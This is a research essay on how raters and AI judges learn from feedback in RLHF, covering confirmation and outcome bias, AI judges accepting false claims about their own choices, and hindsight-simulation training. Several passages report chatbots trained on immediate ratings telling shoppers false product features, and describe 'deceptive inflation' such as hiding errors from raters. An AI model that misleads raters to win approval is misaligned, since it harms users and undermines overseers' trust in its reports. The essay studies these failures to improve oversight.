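Other models of that period did. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran the first game as part of a set of psychological tests on 35 models. Six of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail had a very strong bias towards good news, and the exception was one of Google's. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models the results of both the chosen and the rejected options. On average, a result that supported the model's choice moved its estimate 48% of the way towards that result, while one that counted against the choice moved it only 17%.

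Tests on later models give less consistent results, partly because they measure different things. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, five models played a card game with four decks. Two decks paid more at first but lost money over time, and players saw only the results of the deck they chose. All five models did better than the 120 people who played, and all except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to losses than people did. This doesn't directly contradict evidence that models ignore bad news, because the researchers measured how heavily losses counted relative to gains and didn't estimate separate learning rates for good and bad news.

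Later models can still settle on a choice too early. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model search for gold by repeatedly choosing between two planets. In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time, so neither was better. With the settings that made their answers least random, each model still chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of its runs. The models behaved like the programmers who settled on one of two equally good kinds of patch.

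When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models with those settings learned to choose the better one at least 95% of the time, but rarely went back to check the other. The experiment didn't separate good news from bad, and each model had to answer with a single letter, which left it no room to reason. Models don't always stick to their choices, however. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that, 78% to 91% of the time, several models made the same choice as a player who simply follows the latest result.

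Outside such games, models' biases also depend on the task. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models would revise a conclusion after receiving evidence against it, and found a bias towards the original conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One model almost lost the bias when it had time to think at length. But in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models that were assessing a patient's risk, rather than a choice they had made, gave more weight to bad news. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved their estimates almost 20 percentage points more than equally strong evidence of improvement.

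The bias that Schubert and colleagues found was therefore common among models in 2024, but there is no good evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 have it, because nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between "you played" and "someone else played" on them. A developer who lets a judge learn from past results would need to test that judge on the kind of responses it rates.

### Does an AI judge stand by its choice?

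AI judges can also accept a false claim about which response they preferred. Wu tested 15 models by asking each to compare two responses and then calmly thanking it for preferring the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could still see their original answers in the conversation. When those answers gave a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often, and for DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A judge that is meant to learn from results should therefore probably record its reasons along with its choice, just as the programmer should.

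Models react differently when somebody argues with them. In another of Wu's tests, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) similarly reports that models tended to keep their first answer when they could see it, but that advice against an answer lowered their confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have.

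This makes it hard to predict what an AI judge would learn from a failure. The judge may give the failure too little weight if its prompt merely lists it among past results, but may abandon a sound preference if the developer presents the same failure as a criticism.

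## Does it help to show raters simulated consequences?

A simulation can produce consequences for a rejected response even if nobody uses it. A rater who saw simulated consequences of both responses would have full feedback, though it would be only as accurate as the simulation. Liang and colleagues, who criticised RLHF for making raters predict a response's consequences, built a training method on this idea called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

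### How the method works

In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a response soon after reading it. RLHS makes her wait until she has seen an outcome. With a shopping chatbot, the steps are:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about the products on offer.
2. She decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, which predicts what follows from an action, shows her the outcome. She might learn that her new television lacks a feature she needed.
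4. She rates the chatbot.

Developers then train on these ratings as they would in ordinary RLHF.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two things that a rater might be estimating. Foresight value is the benefit she expects from now on, going by her own beliefs about what will happen. Hindsight value is the benefit she has received by the time she gives her rating. Both are averages of a sum of this form:

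$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *r* is the benefit at step *t*, and it depends on the state of the world *s* and the customer's action *a*. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later benefits count for less. The future states come from the rater's imagination for foresight value, and from the world or a model of it for hindsight value.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot tells her so and she leaves, which is worth 0 to her. A dishonest chatbot tells her that television A has 8K, so she buys it, which is worth −1. Before it arrives, she expects it to be worth +1. If she compares the chatbots then, she rates the dishonest one 1 point higher, and under the Bradley-Terry model she will prefer it 73% of the time. This falls to 27% if she compares them after the delivery, when she rates it 1 point lower.

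With immediate feedback, a chatbot can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by raising the customer's hopes, and training will reinforce whichever works. Rating in hindsight removes the reward for raising hopes, because the chatbot's claims don't change the television's resolution. Similarly, telling the programmer that a patch can handle empty files will raise their expectations, but it won't stop the patch from crashing on an empty file.

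According to Liang and colleagues, the result holds even if the AI system's own world model generates the outcomes. Suppose a chatbot's world model correctly represents television A as having 4K resolution, but the chatbot has learned to claim otherwise. It would probably still simulate the delivery of a 4K television, which would expose the false claim. But if the chatbot claims the television has 8K because its world model is wrong, it will simulate an 8K television, and the customer will be pleased with the bad advice.

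### What the argument assumes

Liang and colleagues assume that the chatbot can influence what the customer decides but not how the world responds to her decision. They also assume that she can accurately judge how much she has benefited so far and that her preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The assumption about the world could fail if the simulator is a language model that reads the chatbot's claims. A confident explanation of a patch may sway the simulator just as it swayed the programmer. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the simulator only the code.

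The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers *N* steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two AI systems is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the numerator contains the gap between the largest and smallest possible benefit at any one step. If benefits range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 18 with no simulated steps, 6.3 with 10 and 0.09 with 50. However, a γ of 0.9 means that something 50 steps away hardly matters. If γ is 0.99, it takes about 760 steps to bring the limit down to 0.09. Hindsight therefore works best when most of the benefit or harm arrives early. A customer discovers that her television has the wrong resolution on the day it arrives, but a simulation that covers the first week of a patch's life will miss a bug that appears in the third.

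### Training chatbots with hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advised shoppers, recommended restaurants and helped people choose online courses. In the shopping task, every scenario had ten products, each with eight features and a price. The customer chose from three of these products. She knew which feature she needed but had to ask the chatbot which products had it.

The chatbots ran on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer. In each comparison, the simulated customer dealt with two shops' chatbots and then chose the shop that had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and then tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 scenarios.

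The main measure, "true utility", depends on what the customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A product with the feature scores 1, unless the customer also wants a low price. In that case, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer wants a television with 8K at a low price, and the two that have 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

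The team trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way of training against a reward model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with the satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
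| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings from the simulated customers, who would have been better off on average if they had bought nothing. In one scenario, all three televisions had 4K resolution, but the chatbot told a customer who needed 8K that two of them had it, and she bought the cheaper one. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that none of them met her requirement. (A utility of 0.18 is better than it looks, because the best possible score is 0 when no product is suitable.)

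Some of this honesty carried over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues tested models they had trained only on shopping on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model's answers are true. The models trained with hindsight did better than the original models, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse.

### What people thought before and after the outcome

The team also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with people, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. In this study, mentioned earlier, only buyers learned how their choice had turned out. The 200 participants were split evenly across ten shopping scenarios, and in each scenario half talked to each version. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had seen the outcome. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

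| Measure | Chatbot trained with immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, even though the one trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the other in none. This is direct evidence that people rating AI advice can miss a difference that matters a great deal to them later. But each participant saw only one chatbot, and someone who saw both might have noticed that the answers conflicted.

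The study also had far fewer independent tests than its 200 participants, because the researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance and people in the same scenario read much the same things. The difference in honesty is still unlikely to be luck. The same chatbot gave the false information in all eight scenarios that had any. If both chatbots had been equally likely to give it in each scenario, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

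The second ratings show that people change their opinion of a chatbot when they learn what its advice led to. They don't show that people become better raters, because each participant took part in only one scenario. Someone who had just bought the wrong television might have rated the next chatbot more carefully, but no participant rated a second one. The researchers also measured satisfaction and regret, not how sure people were of their ratings, so the study doesn't show whether hindsight reduces overconfidence.

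### Products that nobody bought

Comparing partial with oracle hindsight looks like a test of chosen-only feedback. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the product she bought, while oracle hindsight gives her the full set of information. In the results above, partial hindsight achieved more than 90% of oracle hindsight's improvement in utility with both training methods.

This result is encouraging for anyone who can observe only what customers bought, but it is less informative about raters who compare responses. The options the customer rejects here are products, whereas a rater rejects a chatbot. The simulated customer had a purchasing decision to judge in each of the two shops it compared, so even partial hindsight covered both sides of the comparison. The team did not test the programmer's situation, in which a rater learns how the preferred chatbot's advice turned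 out but never learns about the other's.

Information about other products also matters unusually little in the shopping task. A television without 8K is a bad purchase for this customer whatever else the shop sells, so she can judge it without knowing the alternatives. The other products matter mainly when a cheaper one would have done, or when the chatbot wrongly told her that nothing was suitable. If she leaves the shop because of that mistake, she learns nothing from partial hindsight. In the study with people, she would have been no less satisfied after the "outcome" than before it, and she would have had nothing to return. If the task were to find the best of several suitable products, information about the others would probably matter much more.

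### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Liang and colleagues take the small gap between partial and oracle hindsight as a sign that the main problem in their task is mistaken predictions rather than raters' incomplete view. They contrast this with *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies raters who see only part of what an AI did. It proves that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce an AI that misleads raters about its work, wastes effort on impressing them, or does both.

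They call the first failure "deceptive inflation". Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrates it in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. If he was told to clean the house as a child but wanted to play, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, and his parents would overestimate how clean the house was. In the second failure, "overjustification", the AI corrects an underestimate at the expense of the real task. Emmons could carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working. They would judge his effort more accurately, but the cleaning would take longer and he would keep walking past the television they were trying to watch.

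The formal definitions compare the AI with an ideal one that does what the rater really wants. Deceptive inflation occurs when the rater overestimates the AI's work by more than she would overestimate the ideal AI's, and the AI's work also looks better to her than the ideal AI's would. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive. Emmons explains that trial and error is enough to produce deceptive inflation, because training rewards whatever makes the work look good.

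Real outcomes would help with deceptive inflation. If a coding agent hides error messages, the programmer will discover the errors when people use the program. But a simulation helps only if it includes what the rater couldn't see. If Emmons's parents had simulated the next week from what they could see of the living room, the simulation would have left out the dirt under the couch. Outcomes are less useful against overjustification. If an agent pads a patch with comments and progress messages to prove that it works, the patch may still work, and the programmer may never connect it with the time she lost reading it.

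### When the simulator is wrong

If a simulator makes both responses look better than they are by the same amount, this doesn't affect the comparison, because only the difference between their scores counts. Errors that change this difference matter, and their effect depends on whether the rater makes the same errors.

Suppose the programmer judges 100 pairs in which exactly one patch would work. She gets 60 right by reading alone. Now she sees simulated results for both patches before she makes her final choice. If only one patch works in the simulation, she picks it. Otherwise, she goes by her reading.

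| Simulator | Pairs she gets right | How often the simulation supports her first choice, when it shows a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right about each patch 80% of the time, with independent errors | 83 | 59% |
| Predicts that every patch works | 60 | It never shows a difference |
| Misled in exactly the pairs where she is | 60 | 100% |

The first simulator makes mistakes, but it improves her choices a lot and gives her a fair idea of how good her reading was. It predicts both patches correctly in 64 pairs and both incorrectly in only 4. In the other 32, it gets only one right, and she chooses based on her own reading. The simulator that always predicts success is useless, but it doesn't mislead her about which patch is better.

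The last simulator is dangerous because whenever she picks the wrong patch, it shows that patch working and the better one failing. This could happen if it favored confident explanations, as she does. She gets no more pairs right than before, but every simulated result supports her choice. If she had merged her choices instead, 40 of them would have failed and she would have known that something was wrong. Simulated feedback on both patches can therefore leave her more overconfident than real feedback on only the ones she chose. This calculation covers an extreme case, but it suggests that developers need to know how accurate a simulator is in the cases where raters tend to be wrong, as well as its average accuracy.

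The shopping results don't settle how well RLHS works despite such errors. In that task, the system supplied true information about the product, so any outcome the simulated customer saw was correct. A programmer who wanted to know how a deleted patch would have performed over several months would have no such information.

### Can models predict the results of actions?

Models predict a single step fairly well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined turns in which a model working at a computer's command line had explicitly predicted how the computer would respond. The predictions were correct 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after the model was trained to simulate such environments. So the 80% in the example above is not absurd, but the programmer wants to know how a patch will fare over its whole life. If every step depends on the one before and each has a 78.3% chance of being right, a chain of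 five will be entirely right only 29% of the time. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, because a longer simulation misses fewer late consequences but has more chances to go wrong.

Tests of simulators often leave out unwritten rules. *EnvSimBench* (2026), for instance, measures how well models predict the result of one action when they have the exact state of the system and the code that carries out the action. This separates single-step errors from those that build up over several steps, but a good score is little evidence of how well a model would do when the rules are unwritten.

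Other people make prediction harder still. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, had models predict what would happen next in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. Their best model, which they had trained on records of past games, predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time if it knew every player's orders. When it knew only one player's orders, as that player would, the figure fell to 20.8%. In the phases where players' armies move and fight, it was 1.8%, about the same as for a method that assumes everyone else does nothing. (These are strict scores, since one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong.)

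Diplomacy also has a program that applies its rules, so Ni and colleagues could check predictions about moves that nobody had made, which are the equivalent of rejected responses. The models they trained on the game predicted the effects of such moves far less accurately without the other players' orders. The models also overestimated how often their plans would succeed. Larger models and longer game histories did little to close the gap.

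Unlike the result of a move in Diplomacy, the result of a patch's first test run depends mostly on the code. But the patch's later effects depend on what users type into the program and what other programmers change, which a simulator would have to guess. A simulator would also have to guess what happens when someone follows advice on how to ask for a raise. Still, Ni and colleagues found that agents could learn from imagined games despite errors in such guesses, so a simulation can be useful in training without being accurate in every detail.

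Chosen-only feedback can also be a problem for simulators. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs without running them, and deliberately keeps failed runs in the training data. A simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important ones to catch. Similarly, a simulator trained on the patches that a company's programmers merged would have the least evidence about the kinds of patch they usually delete.

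Some researchers already train AI agents on predicted results to avoid running every experiment. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), the simulator is a copy of the model the agent started from, so the two may well make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that predicted results can differ from real ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two corrections: rescaling the predictions to fit some real runs, and running a few of the highest-rated proposals and giving the simulator the results. Checking only the highest-rated proposals can reveal that their predictions were too high, but not that predictions for the rest were too low. Finding those errors requires running some of the lower-rated proposals too.

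### Can models stand in for people?

RLHS also uses AI models to imitate the people who ask for advice, act on it and judge it. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing their simulated customer with 30 participants in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions, such as buying a product or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time.

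Ten out of ten is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would get a perfect score in about one of every 18 tests. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement. If 18 of the 30 people prefer one shop, a model that picks it counts as a perfect match, even though 12 people would have chosen differently.

Matching individuals is much harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, which the researchers considered too low to replace people. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user of coding agents on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. When a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time. A simulated programmer might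 therefore behave plausibly but act on different preferences from the real one's.

A larger comparison found that simulated users are also too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models play airline or shop customers who needed help, using the same 165 tasks and the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and were polite when the agent made mistakes, while people were vaguer and more likely to complain.

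The models also rated conversations more highly than people did. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, gave overall scores that were too high by 18% of the rating scale. The error varied with what was being rated. The model overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did. These errors might therefore not cancel out when its ratings are used to compare two responses. A developer who trained on them could end up with an agent that annoys people in ways the simulated customer's ratings don't reflect.

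Simulated users may also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

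Even a correct outcome can leave out what people care about. In the tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, a program checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the tasks have known faults, which may affect these figures. The "true utility" in the shopping study is also a fixed rule. It probably fits a customer with one strict requirement, but would be a poor measure for someone who is glad to have been talked out of an 8K television.

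### How much the objections matter

The study with people is the best reply to these doubts. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots entirely on the judgments of a simulated customer, and the one trained with hindsight still served real people much better, so the simulated customer was good enough for this purpose. This doesn't guarantee the same result for other kinds of advice, especially since the chatbot's claims were simple facts about products.

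Liang and colleagues also argue that hindsight makes raters less dependent on expertise. In their example, a user asks for code that fits a curve to some data. A rater may prefer the curve that passes through every point, without realising that it will predict new points badly. If she sees both curves applied to new data, she can tell which is better without knowing any statistics. But a computer can run both pieces of code to get these results, so simulation is useful mainly for outcomes that such tests can't cover.

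Better models will probably improve some simulations more than others. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) tested models on all 100 possible moves in a five-by-five grid, and the more capable models simulated them more accurately. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. Instructing a model to behave more like a person didn't clearly help either. When they based such instructions on their own findings, some habits became more lifelike, but overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. (Their three groups of human participants resembled one another at 92.7.)

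They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A developer who used RLHS could similarly check outcomes by putting some responses to real use and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions. The check would have to include rejected responses to reveal the simulator's mistakes about them.

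## Do raters judge soundly once they see both results?

Simulated consequences and follow-ups of rejected responses can both show a rater how the response she didn't choose would have turned out. This will correct a mistaken preference only if she weighs the two results fairly. People who see both results seem to favour the option they chose. Knowing how an option turned out can also distort their judgment of how good it was.

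### Good news about the choice, bad news about the alternative

*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with 20 people each. Participants made 192 choices between pairs of abstract symbols, winning or losing a point each time. In the first experiment they saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and in the second they saw both results.

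The researchers fitted a model to these choices. It keeps an estimate of each symbol's value and moves it part of the way towards every new result. The size of that step is the learning rate, and the full model has four of them, one for each of these events:

- the chosen symbol does better than expected;
- the chosen symbol does worse than expected;
- the rejected symbol does better than expected;
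- the rejected symbol does worse than expected.

Participants who saw both results learned more from good results of the chosen symbol and from bad results of the rejected one. If they had treated all evidence alike, their four learning rates would have been equal, and if they had been generally optimistic, they would have learned more from good results of either symbol. A simpler model, with one rate for results that supported the choice and another for results that counted against it, explained their behaviour better than the model with four.

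### Two equally good agents

A learner like this can come to prefer one of two equally good options. Suppose two AI agents each write patches that work half the time. The programmer starts by estimating 50% for each agent. She merges agent A's patch first and sees how both patches turn out. As in the earlier example of confirmatory updating, she moves each estimate 30% of the way towards a result that supports her choice and 10% of the way towards one that doesn't.

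| First results (equally likely) | Her estimate for A | Her estimate for B | Agent she now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 65% | 55% | A |
| A works, B fails | 65% | 35% | A |
| Both fail | 45% | 35% | A |
| A fails, B works | 45% | 55% | B |

In three cases out of four, she now prefers the agent she happened to choose first. With equal learning rates, she would be undecided whenever both patches worked or both failed. If she keeps choosing A, her estimates will settle around 75% for A and 25% for B, even though both agents work half the time and she has seen every result. She may eventually switch to B after a run of bad luck, and the bias will then favour B in the same way.

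Palminteri and colleagues' participants behaved much like this. In each session, the two symbols in one pair had equal chances of winning, and people with a stronger bias chose one of them more consistently. These people also did worse after the good and bad symbols in a pair swapped their chances of winning, when they needed to learn from bad results for the symbol they favoured.

### A bias or a habit?

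A programmer who sticks with an agent after a failure may have given the failure too little weight, or she may be in the habit of choosing that agent. It is hard to tell which from her choices alone. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, gave 143 people a version of the same task. They found the same bias, but it disappeared when their model included a tendency to repeat past choices.

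Other analyses still find a bias, though a smaller one. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) pooled nine experiments with 363 people and found that allowing for habit reduced the bias without removing it. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, showed that some habit can still appear as bias even in models that allow for it. They simulated people who had the habit but no bias, measured how much bias appeared anyway, and checked whether the real data showed more. The real data did in five of ten experiments on one measure and in four on another. Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback experiment showed more on both measures, but their chosen-only experiment did so on neither. Across all ten experiments, there was still evidence of a real bias.

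The size of the bias decides whether full feedback can correct a mistake. Take the programmer who always merges rewrites, which work 60% of the time, when small fixes work 80% of the time. If she now sees both results in every pair, her estimates will settle around these values while she keeps choosing rewrites:

| Learning rates for supporting and opposing results | Her estimate for rewrites | Her estimate for small fixes | What she does |
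|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 82% | 57% | Keeps merging rewrites |
| 40% and 30% | 67% | 75% | Switches to small fixes |
| Equal | 60% | 80% | Switches to small fixes |

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, work out where the tipping point lies. If the better option succeeds with probability *p* and the worse one with probability *q*, and the learner always picks the option with the higher estimate, she can get stuck on the worse one only if the ratio of her two learning rates is greater than

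$$\sqrt{\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}}$$

For small fixes and rewrites this is about 1.6. The more the options differ, the stronger the bias has to be. (Even a stuck learner can escape through luck. In one of Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations, this took about 500 choices.)

Palminteri and colleagues originally estimated that, among people who saw both results, the less biased half gave supporting results roughly twice the weight of opposing ones, and the more biased half roughly six times. Most of them could therefore have failed to correct a mistake. But Vidal-Perez and colleagues put the average gap between the two learning rates at only about 10 percentage points, as in the middle row of the table, where the programmer corrects her mistake. Full feedback is probably enough for the average person to correct a mistake when one kind of response is clearly better, but it may not be enough for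 strongly biased people or when the options are close in quality.

Habit can also lead a rater to pick the rewrite even when she knows that small fixes work more often.

### Why both results still help

All of this is consistent with the finding that people are better calibrated when they see both results. In Lebreton and colleagues' experiment, calibration improved mainly because participants chose better. Palminteri and colleagues' participants also chose better on average with full feedback. Evidence can change people's minds even when they underweight it, but a programmer who never sees a small fix in use gets no evidence from its use at all.

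A moderate bias may improve choices. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners who saw both results but sometimes picked the option they thought was worse, as people do when they are careless or distracted. The bias exaggerates the difference between the options, which makes such slips rarer. In one example, the better option gave a reward 65% of the time, and a moderately biased learner came to believe the figure was about 80%. Depending on how erratic the choices were, biased learners earned between 1.6% and 5.5% more than learners who kept exact averages. Without slips, the learners who kept exact averages earned about 0.2% more. Learners with a severe bias did worse because they often got stuck on the wrong option.

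The benefit depends on seeing both results. Suppose the programmer has the 30% and 10% learning rates and has correctly settled on small fixes. With full feedback, she will estimate success rates of about 92% for small fixes and 33% for rewrites, a difference of 59 points when the true difference is 20. With chosen-only feedback, if she tries both kinds often enough to form an opinion, she will overrate both, at about 92% and 82%. The difference is then only 10 points, so she is more likely to pick the wrong one by accident. In simulations, Lefebvre and colleagues also found that learning more from good news hurts under chosen-only feedback when both options usually succeed, which is the programmer's situation if her agents are good.

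Groups can tolerate more bias than individuals. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated learners who chose between options that succeeded 90% and 70% of the time and could see each other's choices and results. In groups of five, learners who gave supporting results three times the weight of opposing ones ended up with a 95% chance of picking the better option, compared with 84% for unbiased learners. But in pairs, learners who gave supporting results nine times the weight ended up with a 69% chance, compared with 85% for unbiased learners, because one member of the pair often settled on the better option and the other on the worse.

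These simulations all measure success by how much the learner earns. A bias that helps a rater pick the better response more reliably would improve her preference labels too. But if the developer also asks how much better that response is, the programmer who perceives a 20-point difference as 59 points will greatly overstate it.

### When somebody else made the choice

Valerian Chambon and colleagues (2020) tested whether the bias depends on having made the choice. They ran four experiments with 98 people in total. In three of the experiments, a computer sometimes told participants which option to select. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren't Told What Choices to Make* reports that people still pressed the key themselves in these forced choices but gave good and bad results equal weight. They also learned more slowly than from their own choices.

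The language model that Schubert and colleagues tested showed a similar difference between its own choices and someone else's. *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences?*, an article on humans and rhesus macaques, argues that the main reason learners gain so much more from one mistake by someone else than from one of their own is probably that they didn't make the choice themselves.

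The evidence from Chambon's experiments is weaker than it first looked. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' retest, only one of the four experiments showed a bias on both measures, and that experiment had no forced choices. People may also form habits more from their own choices than from a computer's instructions, which could explain part of the difference. It is still reasonable to expect a colleague to judge the results of the programmer's choices more evenly than the programmer does, but the bias may not disappear.

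### Judging a response by how it turned out

Hindsight bias or outcome bias can still mislead a rater who reads the results. Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency, after learning that something happened, to overestimate how well one could have predicted it. If a patch crashes, for example, the rater may think she saw the crash coming. Outcome bias, the subject of a 1988 article by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, is the tendency to let a result unfairly change one's opinion of the decision that led to it. A rater with this bias may think that whoever approved the patch must have been careless.

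van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, measured outcome bias in 62 doctors who supervise trainees in general practice. Each supervisor read six invented cases that could have had either of two diagnoses. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient got worse because of an undetected clot. Everything before the ending was identical.

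On a scale of 1 to 10, supervisors gave the trainee's reasoning an average of 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so a bad ending moved the average from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad ending (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80 after a good one). About 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, not the result, so they may not have realised that the result had influenced them.

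These supervisors showed outcome bias even though they hadn't treated the patients. Asking a colleague to read the results may therefore reduce the tendency to favour one's own choice without reducing outcome bias. Reflection didn't help either, as the supervisors' scores barely changed when they scored each trainee again after writing their comments. Van Sassen and colleagues add that, according to earlier research, warning reviewers about outcome bias doesn't work.

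The comparison with AI raters is limited because the supervisors were supposed to grade reasoning, whereas a rater of patches wants to know which patch works, and the result is evidence about that. Her mistake would be to give one result too much weight.

### What one result can show

Suppose two AI responses give advice on how to ask for a raise. Response A would work for 60% of the people who followed it, and response B for 40%. A rater sees the result for one person who followed A and one who followed B. In 100 such comparisons, on average, both people get the same result in 48, only A succeeds in 36, and only B succeeds in 16. So when the results differ, the worse advice has the better result about 31% of the time.

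If a rater knows that one response has a 60% chance of success and the other 40%, but not which is which, then seeing A succeed and B fail should make her 69% sure that A is better. If she had good reasons beforehand to be 80% sure that B was better, she should still be 64% sure of it. A rater with outcome bias would switch to A and might feel that she had doubted B all along.

More results gradually solve this problem. After ten people have followed each piece of advice, the worse one will still have the better record 13% of the time. After 50 people have followed each, this falls to about 2%.

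This kind of luck harms a reward model less than it harms the rater's learning. If 100 raters each see one result per response, their mistakes partly cancel out, and most of those who see a difference will favour the better advice. The exception is when one response prevents a rare disaster.

Even when raters see accurate results for both responses, they can favor the one that is worse on average, because a preference for the better result doesn't record how much better it was. Suppose two patches clear out old customer records. One makes a backup first, which takes a minute every run. The other skips the backup, and once in 100 runs it deletes something important that takes 1,000 minutes to restore. The patch without a backup therefore adds an average of ten minutes per run, while the other adds one. But if 100 raters each see one run of both patches and prefer the one that did better, about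 99 will prefer the patch without a backup, which gives it a lead of 4.6 points in the Bradley-Terry model.

There is some evidence that rare events also mislead people who see results repeatedly. Palminteri and colleagues mention earlier studies in which full feedback could worsen people's choices when one option had rare good outcomes.

### How to reveal the results

These findings suggest three changes to how developers show results to raters. Researchers have tested parts of these changes in other tasks, but none of the experiments described here tested them with people who compare AI responses.

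A rater could record her preference, her confidence and her reason before she sees any result. She can't later persuade herself that she expected the failure, and the developer can compare her confidence with her accuracy. This is unlikely to be enough by itself, because people in the symbol experiments stated their confidence before every result and could still be overconfident. But nobody showed them how often they had been right at each level of confidence, and a developer could easily show raters this.

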